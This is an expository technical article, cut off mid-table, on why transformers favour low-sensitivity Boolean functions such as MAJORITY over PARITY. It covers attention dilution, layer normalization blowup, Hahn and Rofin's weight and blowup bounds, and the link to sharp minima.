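# Low sensitivity, flat minima and input robustness in trained transformers

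## Sensitivity to inputs, sharpness of minima, and the claim that joins them

Many functions can fit the same training examples but differ on other inputs. A network's architecture and training algorithm together favour some of these functions over others, a preference called an inductive bias. Transformers tend to learn functions whose output changes little when one token of the input changes. This is called low-sensitivity bias.

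*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports two results that needed explaining. When transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads its input one token at a time) were trained to zero error on the same randomly labelled bitstrings, the transformers consistently learned functions of lower sensitivity. The transformers also struggled to learn PARITY, the task of telling whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, on 40-bit strings. LSTMs learned it easily at that length, and both architectures learned it at lengths up to 20.

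Transformers have trouble learning PARITY even though they can express it. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes it, but found that gradient training did not reach such a solution in practice. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proposed an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They proved that, on long inputs, a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is brittle, meaning that tiny changes to its weights change its outputs a great deal. If training tends to end at less brittle weights, it will tend to end at less sensitive functions.

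### How a transformer processes a string

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of words, patches of an image or, in most of the theory, single bits with value −1 or +1. It turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention scores every position for its relevance to the one being updated, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted average of linearly transformed vectors from the whole sequence. A small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position separately. Residual connections add each step's input to its output, so a layer amends a vector instead of replacing it. In Hahn and Rofin's model, the prediction is a linear function of the vector at the last position.

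The averaging already hints at why sensitivity might be hard to come by. If attention spreads its weight evenly over $n$ positions, changing one token moves the average by something of order $1/n$, which is very little when the input is long. For the prediction to flip, some later operation has to make that small difference large again. Large weights can do it. So can layer normalization, which rescales the vector $y$ at each position:

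$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(y)=\frac{y-\mathrm{mean}(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(y)+\varepsilon}}$$

Here the mean and the variance $\sigma^2$ are taken over the coordinates of $y$, and $\varepsilon\ge 0$ is a small constant that guards against division by zero. The normalization factor, $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2(y)+\varepsilon}$, multiplies the centred vector and is large when the coordinates of $y$ are nearly equal. If their standard deviation is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the factor is about 100, and a difference of 0.001 between the vectors for two inputs grows to roughly 0.1. The constant $\varepsilon$ caps the factor at $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about 316 for $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. Much of the theory concerns $\varepsilon=0$, where there is no cap. Implementations differ in where they apply layer normalization; Hahn and Rofin place it after the MLP and need only that it occurs at least once.

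### Sensitivity

Write $x^{\oplus i}$ for the string $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. Hahn and Rofin define the sensitivity of a function $f$ at the input $x$ as

$$s(x,f)=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\right|^2$$

and the average sensitivity as the mean of this over all $2^n$ strings of length $n$:

$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x\in\{\pm1\}^n}s(x,f)$$

When outputs are −1 or +1, a flip that changes the output changes it by 2. The square of this change is 4, and the factor ¼ scales it to 1, so sensitivity at $x$ is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The squared form also covers functions with real-valued outputs, such as a network's raw predictions.

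Papers scale sensitivity differently, so their numbers can't always be compared directly. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) uses outputs 0 and 1, so it omits the ¼. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide average sensitivity by $n$, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. On that scale, PARITY has a value of 1 and a typical random function has a value of about ½.

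Four functions serve as standard examples. PARITY multiplies the bits together, so its output is +1 when the number of −1s is even. MAJORITY returns the more common value, FIRST returns the first bit, and MEAN returns the average of the bits, a number between −1 and 1.

| Function | Sensitivity at the eight inputs of length 3 | Average, n = 3 | Average, general n |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 3 at all eight | 3 | n |
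| MAJORITY | 2 at six, 0 at two | 1.5 | about 0.8√n |
| FIRST | 1 at all eight | 1 | 1 |
| MEAN | 1/3 at all eight | 1/3 | 1/n |

PARITY has sensitivity $n$ because flipping any of its $n$ input bits changes the output. FIRST has sensitivity $1$ because its output changes only when the first bit is flipped. For MEAN, flipping any bit changes the output by $2/n$. A quarter of the square of that change is $1/n^2$, and summing over the $n$ bits gives a sensitivity of $1/n$.

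In MAJORITY, a bit decides the outcome only if the others split evenly. With three bits, the other two disagree half the time, so each bit matters on half of all inputs and the average sensitivity is $3\times\tfrac12=1.5$. For any odd $n$, the probability of an even split is $\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\,2^{-(n-1)}$, which is approximately $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ for large $n$. The average sensitivity is $n$ times this probability, so it grows like $\sqrt{2/\pi}\cdot\sqrt n$. O'Donnell (2021) sets this calculation as an exercise in his textbook on Boolean functions. At 101 bits, the average sensitivity of MAJORITY is about 8, compared with 101 for PARITY.

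Average sensitivity does not show how sensitivity varies across strings. At odd length, MAJORITY has sensitivity $(n+1)/2$ on strings one vote from a tie and zero on all others. For a 101-bit string with 51 ones, flipping any one of those ones changes the answer, while no single flip changes it for a string with 60 ones. FIRST has a lower average sensitivity than MAJORITY, but its sensitivity is never zero. For this reason, Kövér and colleagues use the sensitivity profile, which counts the strings at each sensitivity value. Their results on which functions a transformer can learn depend on the number of strings with sensitivity zero.

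### Sensitivity as a sum over parities

PARITY matters to this theory for more than its difficulty. For any set $P$ of positions, let $\chi_P(x)$ be the product of the bits in $P$, that is, the parity of that part of the string. Every real-valued function on bitstrings has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of these parities,

$$f(x)=\sum_{P}\lambda_P\,\chi_P(x),$$

and O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls it the Fourier expansion. MAJORITY on three bits, for example, is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$.

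Average sensitivity can be read directly off the weights:

$$as_n(f)=\sum_{P}\lambda_P^2\,|P|$$

Flipping bit $i$ reverses the sign of every parity that contains $i$ and leaves the others unchanged, so the output changes by twice the sum of the terms that flip. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the cross terms average to zero, and a quarter of the mean squared change over all inputs is the sum of $\lambda_P^2$ over the sets $P$ that contain $i$. Summing over all $i$ counts each $\lambda_P^2$ once for every position in $P$. For three-bit MAJORITY, the three single-bit terms contribute ¼ each and the triple contributes $\tfrac14\times3$, which again gives 1.5.

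When outputs are ±1, the squared weights sum to one, and average sensitivity is the average size of the parities that make up the function, weighted by those squares. A function is sensitive to the extent that it depends on many bits jointly. Hahn and Rofin use this identity to connect their results to Abbe and colleagues' separate 2023 proposal that networks prefer functions built from low-degree terms. Low degree implies low average sensitivity, so evidence for one preference bears on the other.

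### Sharp and flat minima

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures the error on the training data. Ideally, it ends near a minimum, and minima differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. For example, the losses $w^2$ and $100w^2$, each with a single weight $w$, are both zero at $w=0$. Moving the weight by 0.1 raises the first to 0.01 and the second to 1, so the first minimum is flat and the second is sharp.

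A transformer has far too many weights to inspect one at a time, so Hahn and Rofin move all of them at once in a random direction. If $T_\theta(x)$ is the output of the transformer with weights $\theta$, its average-direction sharpness is

$$L_{\rho,n}(T)=\mathbb E_{x\in\{\pm1\}^n}\;\mathbb E_{\|\Delta\|_2=\rho}\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\right)^2$$

The inner expectation is over all weight changes $\Delta$ of norm $\rho$, and the outer one is over all inputs. $\theta$ excludes the positional vectors, partly because their number grows with input length, which would distort comparisons between lengths. The formula uses outputs rather than a loss, but for a transformer that fits its target exactly, it equals the mean squared error that the perturbation introduces. With targets of ±1, a value of 1 means that the perturbed model has the same error as a model that always outputs 0.

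Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that weights at a flat minimum can be specified with less precision, so the network is simpler and should generalize better. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2017, when they found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalization than training with small ones.

However, a network's sharpness can change even when the function it computes does not. This happens, for example, if one multiplies the weights going into a rectified linear unit (a common building block of an MLP) by ten and divides the weights coming out by ten. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, acknowledge this dependence on parameterization. They address it by considering sharpness together with the size of the weights, since simple rescalings that lower one often raise the other. Hahn and Rofin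 caution that the relation between sharpness and generalization on real data is not straightforward.

### Four claims in a chain

With these definitions in place, the explanation of low-sensitivity bias, together with the benefit that some researchers draw from it, comes apart into four claims:

1. A transformer needs large weights or large normalization factors to compute a function of high average sensitivity.
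2. Such solutions are sharp.
3. Training tends not to end at sharp solutions.
4. The less sensitive functions at which it does end resist perturbation of their inputs.

Each has its own evidence, and each can fail while the other three hold.

High average sensitivity provably requires large weights or normalization factors, and Hahn and Rofin's bound gives how large they must jointly be for a given average sensitivity and input length $n$. Depth also limits sensitivity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer has average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, so a single layer cannot compute PARITY on long inputs. The same paper gives a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY without layer normalization. Its positional vectors can grow with input length, but no faster than a polynomial. This is compatible with Hahn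 and Rofin's bound, whose constant includes the size of the positional vectors, but it shows that extreme normalization is only one way to achieve high sensitivity.

There is also a theorem that sensitive solutions are sharp, but it only covers the limit of very long inputs. It gives a useful bound for functions like PARITY, whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, but not for MAJORITY. It does not specify the length at which the effect becomes noticeable, so a sensitive function could in principle have a fairly flat solution at the lengths people use.

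The claim about training appears to have the weakest support. Hahn and Rofin state that their theorems describe the loss landscape and leave the dynamics of training open. To connect the two, they cite separate work suggesting that gradient methods favour flatter minima. Lintilhac and Shaikh assume this connection by studying an idealized learner that minimizes loss, weight size and sharpness together. Training does sometimes end in a sharp region, however. Hahn and Rofin obtained transformers that fit PARITY at 25 bits, and sharpness rose steeply when the loss fell.

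On bitstrings, low average sensitivity guarantees some robustness to random noise. If noise flips each bit independently with probability $\delta$, the output of a ±1-valued function changes with probability at most $\delta$ times its average sensitivity, which is another of O'Donnell's exercises. At 101 bits and 1% noise, the output of MAJORITY changes at most about 8% of the time, and the output of PARITY changes more than 40% of the time. The bound doesn't cover adversarial changes. FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1, but an adversary who knows which bit to flip can change its output on every input.

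Because images and text have no bits to flip, *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures sensitivity by adding noise to one image patch or word embedding at a time and counting how often the prediction changes. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues report that lower sensitivity goes along with better robustness to corrupted images and with flatter minima. These are correlations in trained networks, and the theorems about bitstrings do not imply them. The bias toward low sensitivity is also less settled outside the Boolean setting. On two standard datasets of film reviews, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find the consistent convergence to low sensitivity that they had seen on bitstrings.

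## How weight size and layer normalization limit sensitivity

Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that attention dilutes the effect of any single token. Changing one of the $n$ input tokens, other than the last, moves the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$. The constant depends on the weights but not on the input length.

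Suppose every attention score lies between $-A$ and $A$. Softmax turns scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum over all $n$ positions, so no weight exceeds $e^{A}/(ne^{-A})=e^{2A}/n$. Flipping one bit changes the vector at its own position by a fixed amount and contributes at most $e^{2A}/n$ of that change to the average at any other position. The flip also changes the score of its position, which shifts the remaining weights, but the total shift is again of order $1/n$. In the next layer, the flipped position still has a weight of order $1/n$, and the vectors at the other positions have each changed by order $1/n$, so their average has too. Each further layer increases the constant, but the change stays of order $1/n$.

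This is a serious problem for PARITY, where every string has $n$ neighbours with the opposite answer. The outputs for neighbouring strings get closer together as $n$ grows, so a transformer can still put every string on the correct side of zero, but its predicted probabilities approach ½. Recurrent networks don't have this problem, because they can store the parity of the bits read so far and flip it whenever they read a one.

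The constant can be very large. Yingcong Li and colleagues derived a related stability bound in *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023). One step of their proof multiplies a change in the input by $2\Gamma e^{2\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ bounds the size of the weights. This factor is about 15 for $\Gamma=1$ and about 220,000 for $\Gamma=5$.

### Why the bound underestimates transformers

Transformers learn FIRST easily, although the $1/n$ bound makes it look as hard as PARITY. The bound applies to every bit separately, so even though only one bit matters in FIRST, that bit should affect the output by at most order $1/n$.

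They can do so because the constant grows exponentially with the attention scores. Suppose a head gives the first position a score of $c$ and all other positions a score of 0. The first position then has the weight

$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+n-1}.$$

With 1,000 tokens and $c=1$, this is about 0.3%. With $c=\log 1000\approx 6.9$ (natural log), it is 50%. So scores that grow only as fast as $\log n$ are enough to cancel the $1/n$.

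The dilution shows up in practice when the input length changes. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, trained transformers on FIRST with strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000. Accuracy on the long strings was imperfect, and after training at length 10 it was hardly better than chance. They attribute this to attention scores large enough for the training lengths but too small for longer strings. When they multiplied all attention scores by $\log n$, the models reached perfect accuracy regardless of training length. The same change helped an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 11.4 to 12.4 on longer sentences.

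A head can give half of its weight to one position, but not to each of $n$ positions. This separates FIRST from PARITY, and a bound has to consider all the bits together to capture the difference.

### Adding up the influence of all bits

Hahn and Rofin bound the sum of the influences instead. Let $\hat a_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in some head of the first layer, and let $I_q[\hat a_{ij}]$ be the amount by which it changes when bit $q$ flips. With $H$ heads in each layer, all but a fraction $H/n^2$ of the strings of length $n$ satisfy

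$$\sum_{q=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} I_q[\hat a_{ij}]\;\le\;136\log n+10$$

for every head and every position $i$. The key and query matrices, which determine the scores, don't appear on the right. However large the first-layer scores are, flipping all the bits one by one moves the attention weights by a total of only order $\log n$. The large scores that FIRST requires are therefore allowed.

The proof relies on positions competing for attention. It fixes the attending position and ranks the others by how much attention they could draw. In the first layer, each position's score depends only on its own bit and the attending position's bit. One of the two bit values draws more attention, and in a random string roughly half of the positions have this favoured value. At least a quarter of the $q-1$ positions ranked above the $q$-th almost certainly have it, so the $q$-th position's share of attention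 is at most about $4/q$. Summing this bound over all ranks gives about $4\log n$. The large constant comes mostly from the top-ranked positions, which have too few competitors for the probability argument to work, so the proof assumes the maximum for each of them.

The constants in the logarithmic bound are too large for it to help with short inputs. If a set of weights sums to one, a single flip can change them by at most 2 in total, so the double sum never exceeds $2n$. The logarithmic bound is smaller than $2n$ only above about 415 tokens.

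The bound also fails on some strings, as Hahn and Rofin show with the OR function, which outputs 1 if a string contains any ones. Suppose a head gives every 1 a score of $\log n$ and every 0 a score of $-\log n$. On the all-zero string, each position has weight $1/n$. If any one bit becomes a 1, that position receives almost all the attention. At $n=100$, its weight jumps from 0.01 to about 0.99. Since this happens for each of the $n$ bits, the double sum is at least $n-2$. In a typical string, about half of the bits are already ones, and one more changes the weights little. OR's sensitivity is likewise $n$ at the all-zero string, but its average sensitivity is close to zero.

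"Almost all strings" here means almost all strings of uniformly random bits. Inputs in which the attention-drawing token is rare are more like the all-zero string, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover them.

### Higher layers and the constant C

The competition argument doesn't extend beyond the first layer. There, each vector already mixes information from the whole string, so the scores of different positions can rise and fall together. For these layers, Hahn and Rofin return to a bound that holds on every input and depends exponentially on the weights. They collect all the dependence on weights in a constant $C$, which is the product of

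$$\exp\Big(4d\,\max_h\sum_{i=2}^{L}\big\|K_{i,h}^{T}Q_{i,h}\big\|_2\Big)$$

and a polynomial factor. Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, $L$ is the number of layers, and $K_{i,h}$ and $Q_{i,h}$ are the key and query matrices of head $h$ in layer $i$. The norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The sum starts at layer 2 because the first layer's keys and queries no longer matter. The polynomial factor includes the number of heads, the norms of the other weight matrices and the size of the largest token or positional vector.

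$C$ is enormous for ordinary networks. For two layers, $d=128$ and a key-query norm of 1 in the second layer, the exponential is $e^{512}$, or about $10^{222}$. Even with a norm of 0.1, it is above $10^{22}$.

Some dependence on the higher layers' keys and queries is unavoidable. Suppose the vector at one position contains a weak parity signal, of size about $1/n$, and the vector at another contains its negation. Another layer that multiplies scores by $n^2$ can attend almost entirely to one position or the other depending on the parity, which turns the weak signal into a strong one. Hahn and Rofin don't know whether the dependence has to be exponential.

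### How layer normalization amplifies small differences

With $\varepsilon=0$, layer normalization can amplify a difference by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, and that after attention one string gives $(\delta,-\delta)$ and its neighbour gives $(-\delta,\delta)$, where $\delta>0$. Both vectors have mean zero and standard deviation $\delta$, so normalization divides them by $\delta$ and returns $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, however small $\delta$ is.

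With positive $\varepsilon$, the first coordinate becomes $\delta/\sqrt{\delta^2+\varepsilon}$ instead:

| $\delta$ | Output, $\varepsilon=0$ | Output, $\varepsilon=0.00001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±1 | ±1.00 |
| 0.01 | ±1 | ±0.95 |
| 0.001 | ±1 | ±0.30 |
| 0.0001 | ±1 | ±0.03 |

The change occurs near $\delta=\sqrt\varepsilon\approx0.003$. Well above this value, normalization restores the difference almost completely. Well below it, normalization multiplies the difference by a nearly constant factor of 316, so the output shrinks in proportion to the input.

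Chiang and Cholak used this effect in their hand-built transformer for PARITY. Their network has two layers and classifies the string at an extra token placed at the start. Each positional vector contains the position divided by the length ($i/n$) and a number that alternates between +1 and −1.

The first layer attends evenly to the whole string, which gives the fraction of ones, $k/n$. Its MLP compares $k/n with $i/n$ at every position $i$ and outputs $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero everywhere else. The second layer has two heads, one favouring odd positions and the other even positions. Subtracting the even head's average from the odd head's gives a positive number if $k$, the number of ones, is odd and a negative number if it is even.

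This network is correct at every length, and Chiang and Cholak confirmed perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 bits. But it averages twice, and the marked position contributes only about $1/n$ each time. For even $n$, the output is at most $2/n^2$ in size. At $n=100$ this is 0.0002, which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50005.

To make the network confident, they added a layer that places the output $s$ in one coordinate, $-s$ in a second and zeros in the rest. Layer normalization with $\varepsilon=0$ then rescales $s$ to a fixed size, as in the two-coordinate example, so the final weights can make the prediction as confident as desired for strings of any length. With positive $\varepsilon$, layer normalization improved the prediction, but confidence fell again as strings grew longer.

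### A lower bound on weights and blowup together

Since either large weights or strong normalization can produce sensitivity, a bound has to include both. Hahn and Rofin measure the second with the blowup. For each layer they take the largest normalization factor at any position, add one, and multiply the results over all layers. If $N_w^{(k)}(x)$ is the factor at position $w$ in layer $k$, then

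$$\mathrm{Blowup}(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{L}\;\max_{w}\big(1+N_w^{(k)}(x)\big).$$

Their Theorem 4 concerns individual strings. For all but a fraction $H/n^2$ of them,

$$\frac{s(x,f)}{C\sqrt{n\log n}}\;\le\;\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Blowup}(x^{\oplus i})^2 .$$

If $f$ is sensitive at $x$, then $C$ is large or the blowup is large, either at $x$ or on average over its neighbours. The neighbours matter because we measure sensitivity by comparing the network's run on $x$ with its run on a neighbour, and normalization can amplify the difference in either run.

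The factor $\sqrt{n\log n}$ comes from combining the first-layer bound with the blowup. The total influence of all bits after the first layer is of order $\log n$. If every neighbour of $x$ had the same blowup, sensitivity would be at most of order $\log n$ times $C$ times the squared blowup. But the blowup may be largest for the flips with the most influence. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality covers this case but weakens the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt n$.

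Averaging over all strings gives Corollary 5:

$$C\cdot\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\big]\;\ge\;\frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n\log n}}-\frac{H}{n}.$$

The last term covers the exceptional strings, which make up at most a fraction $H/n^2$ and have a sensitivity of at most $n$. It is small for long inputs. The main term behaves very differently for the four standard functions:

| Function | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | Behaviour as n grows |
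|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 4.7 | 33 | grows like √(n / log n) |
| MAJORITY | 0.37 | 0.26 | shrinks like 1 / √(log n) |
| FIRST | 0.047 | 0.0033 | shrinks like 1 / √(n log n) |
| MEAN | 0.0005 | 0.0000003 | shrinks faster than 1 / n |

Neither $C$ nor the blowup can be smaller than 1, so a lower bound below 1 does not constrain the network. The bound grows with input length only for PARITY, so if a family of transformers computes PARITY on increasingly long inputs, its weights or its blowup must grow.

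The constant $C$ is too large for the inequality to constrain networks at practical input lengths. Its polynomial part contains a factor of $25\sqrt d\,H$, and the other factors are at least 1, so with $d=128$ and two heads the polynomial part is at least about 566. PARITY's main term doesn't reach 566 until inputs are nearly five million bits long. At any shorter length, the inequality holds even for a network with small weights and no unusual blowup. The exponential part of $C$ makes this length much greater. The corollary therefore shows how the requirement scales, but it can't explain why a particular network fails on PARITY at 40 bits.

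Theorem 4 tells us more about MAJORITY than the corollary does. MAJORITY's average sensitivity is too low to require the blowup to grow, but strings one vote from a tie have a sensitivity of $(n+1)/2$. For fixed weights, the blowup on these strings or their neighbours has to grow like $n^{1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. About 16% of strings are this close to a tie at 101 bits, and about 1.6% at 10,001 bits. This fits the obvious way to compute MAJORITY, which is to average the bits and compare the result with one half. Near a tie, the average differs from one half by only about $1/n$, so the transformer has to amplify the gap before it can make a confident prediction, while elsewhere the gap is already large enough.

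### The measured trade-off

The corollary suggests an experiment. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $C$ depends exponentially on the weights, so at a given input length, a network with smaller weights should have a larger log blowup. For PARITY, weight size and log blowup together should increase with length.

Hahn and Rofin tested this with two-layer encoders with two heads per layer and 128-dimensional vectors. They trained each model on one of the four functions at one input length. To vary the weight sizes, they randomly chose a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.0005 and a weight decay between 0 and 0.4, where a higher weight decay shrinks weights more during training. They discarded models with a mean squared error above 0.001. For the rest, they measured the parameter norm, excluding the positional vectors, and the product of the largest normalization factors.

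For all four functions, models with a smaller parameter norm had a larger blowup, and the log blowup was close to linear in the norm. This relation visibly depended on input length only for PARITY. At 5 bits, PARITY looked like the other functions, but at 10, 15 and 20 bits, models computing it needed a larger parameter norm for the same blowup.

The dependence on length is better evidence for the theory than the trade-off between parameter norm and blowup, which probably has a simpler cause. The trade-off appears even for MEAN, where the corollary does not require it. Halving all the weights that feed a normalization halves the standard deviation of its input and doubles its normalization factor, so the output stays the same as long as $\varepsilon$ is negligible. A transformer can therefore trade parameter norm for blowup whatever function it computes.

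The experiment also can't test the inequality directly, because $C$ is so large that no network this small could come close to violating it. Between 5 and 20 bits, PARITY's main term grows by only about 50%. The measured shift is in the predicted direction and occurs only for the predicted function, but its size doesn't follow from the theorem.

### What ε does at practical settings

Chiang and Cholak note that the original definition of layer normalization had no $\varepsilon$, but that every implementation they knew of adds one. They trained their own models with $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, which caps each normalization factor at about 316.

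The cap applies to every normalization separately. As Kövér and colleagues show, it limits the total blowup to

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\Big)^{L},$$

which is about 100,000 for two layers at this setting. Because this limit doesn't depend on the input length, the influence of a single bit on the final output is again of order $1/n$, and for fixed weights the original problem returns on long enough inputs.

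The input length up to which layer normalization can compensate for a small output depends on the network. For an input of $n$ bits, the unnormalized output of Chiang and Cholak's construction is at most $2/n^2$. One normalization that amplifies this by 316 can bring it to a size of 1 only up to about 25 bits. Two in succession could do so up to about 450 bits, and larger output weights could extend this further. These lengths are upper limits, because a normalization amplifies by its full factor only when its input is nearly constant across coordinates.

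A practical $\varepsilon$ therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from computing PARITY on short strings. Hahn and Rofin trained models on PARITY at lengths up to 30 using the standard PyTorch encoder. Under their corollary, the cap is even less of an obstacle, because a two-layer blowup of 100,000 satisfies the inequality at any realistic length. The cap matters more for how a fixed network behaves as its inputs get longer.

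### Where the normalization sits and whether it centres

Like Hahn and Rofin, Kövér and colleagues place layer normalization after the MLP and state that its location doesn't affect their results. Many current language models instead use pre-normalization, which normalizes the input of each attention or MLP block, so the residual connections carry unnormalized vectors from layer to layer. A block can still amplify a small difference in its input, but it adds the result to a vector that may already be large, and a final normalization divides by the size of the total. This could weaken the effect of any single large factor. The trade-off experiment doesn't settle whether it does, since PyTorch's standard encoder normalizes after each residual addition by default.

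Many language models also use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(y)=\frac{y}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(y^2)+\varepsilon}}$$

RMSNorm gives the same result as layer normalization on $(\delta,-\delta)$, because the mean is already zero. Chiang and Cholak's normalized construction would also work unchanged, since it stores every value together with its negative. But on a vector such as $(1+\delta,1-\delta)$, layer normalization subtracts the shared 1 and scales the remainder up to $(1,-1)$, while RMSNorm leaves the vector almost unchanged. RMSNorm amplifies a small difference only when the whole vector is close to zero, whereas layer normalization does so when the coordinates are close to each other. A proof for RMSNorm would have to define the blowup with the root mean square instead of the standard deviation.

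### Transformers without normalization

Removing layer normalization eliminates one source of amplification, but large weights can still amplify differences between inputs. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* shows that how sensitive attention can be without normalization depends on the model's depth.

With one layer, larger weights don't raise the limit on average sensitivity. The output of each attention head is a ratio of two sums, and each bit contributes separately to each sum. Whether the network outputs a 1 therefore depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials in the input bits, whose degree doesn't grow with $n$. Daniel Kane proved in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has average sensitivity of at most about $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, however large the coefficients are. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin's finding that the keys and queries of the first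 layer don't contribute to $C$. The limit also applies to networks that give the correct answer by a tiny margin, which bounds on real-valued outputs would miss. It is nearly exact, because one layer can compute MAJORITY, whose average sensitivity is of order $\sqrt n$.

With four layers, very large attention scores can replace normalization. The paper's PARITY construction first splits the string into a fixed number of parts, because the method only works when ones are a small share of the input. For each part, the next layer computes a number that encodes how many ones there are. Another layer combines this number with positional vectors that grow like $i^{10}$ to produce a very large quantity that still depends on the count. The last layer uses this quantity to set the attention scores, so that the position whose index equals the count scores higher than every other position by a margin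 of order $n^6$. Almost all the attention goes to that position, and its sign, which alternates between positions, gives the parity. Unlike Chiang and Cholak's unnormalized network, this one is confident, because its output for each part is close to +1 or −1.

The drawback is that the positional vectors become very large. At position 100, $i^{10}$ is already $10^{20}$, though the paper presents this polynomial growth as practical. Layer normalization, when present, bounds the length of the vectors entering the higher layers, so only the key and query matrices can make scores large. Without it, large positional vectors can produce the large scores instead.

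### Causal decoders

Hahn and Rofin's theorems apply to encoders, in which every position can attend to the whole string. Most language models are causal decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Hahn and Rofin leave this case open, and Kövér and colleagues also study encoders.

The first step of the argument changes in a causal decoder because the second position averages over only two tokens. Flipping the first bit can change that average by about a half, however long the string is. Early positions can therefore be highly sensitive to early bits, and later positions attend to those positions.

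A rough calculation suggests that flipping one bit still has a small effect under causal masking when attention is spread evenly. Flipping the first bit moves position $j$ by about $1/j$. If the last position then averages over the whole string, it moves by about $(\log n)/n$ instead of $1/n$, or 0.7% instead of 0.1% at 1,000 tokens. The calculation does not cover heads that concentrate on a few early positions, where a causal decoder would have the most room to be sensitive.

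The results in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* apply to causal decoders. With one layer, masking makes no difference, because the last position sees every token with or without it and no other position affects the output. The four-layer construction also works under masking, since it needs attention only at the last position. An earlier two-layer construction, published by Andy Yang and colleagues in 2025, handles causal masking too, but it needs layer normalization with $\varepsilon=0$ and attention that selects only the highest-scoring positions. Causal decoders can thus express PARITY, as encoders can, but no one has yet proved whether they need the same combination of weights and blowup to do so.

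## Why sensitive solutions sit in sharp minima

Layer normalization can amplify a small difference between two strings only when the vector it receives is nearly constant across its coordinates. A random change to the weights usually destroys this condition. Hahn and Rofin's main result, Theorem 6, relies on this fact and implies that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, almost any small change to its weights stops it from doing so.

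Suppose two neighbouring strings produce the vectors (0.001, −0.001) and (−0.001, 0.001), which layer normalization with $\varepsilon=0$ maps to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If a change to the weights adds a bias of (0.01, −0.01) to both vectors, they become (0.011, −0.011) and (0.009, −0.009). Both now normalize to (1, −1), so the network can no longer distinguish the two strings.

With only two coordinates, the difference disappears. In wider vectors, a random bias rarely aligns with the signal, so some of the signal remains. If the signal has a standard deviation of 0.001 across 128 coordinates, adding a bias with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduces the normalization factor from 1,000 to about 100, so the difference that reaches the next layer is about a tenth of its original size.

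### What Theorem 6 states

The theorem covers transformers with $L$ layers and vectors of length $d$. It requires that $d>12L$ and that the output lies between −1 and 1 on every input. Let $\Lambda(\rho)$ be the limit of the average-direction sharpness as $n$ grows, for weight changes of norm $\rho$, and let $\mu$ be the limit of the average sensitivity divided by $n$. If one of these quantities does not converge, the limit stands for the lowest level it keeps returning to. The theorem then gives

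$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\Lambda(\rho)\ge\frac{\mu}{2}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}.$$

Here $\Omega(d)$ is an unspecified positive multiple of $d$, so the last term shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. Hahn and Rofin state that the 2 can be dropped when the outputs are always −1 or +1.

PARITY has an average sensitivity of $n$, so for wide transformers the bound is close to 1, the error of a model that always outputs 0. For MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, average sensitivity divided by $n$ tends to zero. The theorem gives no information for these functions, because sharpness is never negative.

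The order of the limits is essential. The length goes to infinity first, at a fixed perturbation size, and only then does the perturbation shrink. To see why, suppose that two neighbouring strings of length $n$ produce the vectors $\pm(1/n,-1/n)$ and that a weight change adds $(b,-b)$. Normalization still separates the strings if $b$ is smaller than $1/n$, and otherwise the difference is lost:

| Added bias $b$ | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
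|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| 0.003 | kept | kept | lost | lost |
| 0.0003 | kept | kept | kept | lost |

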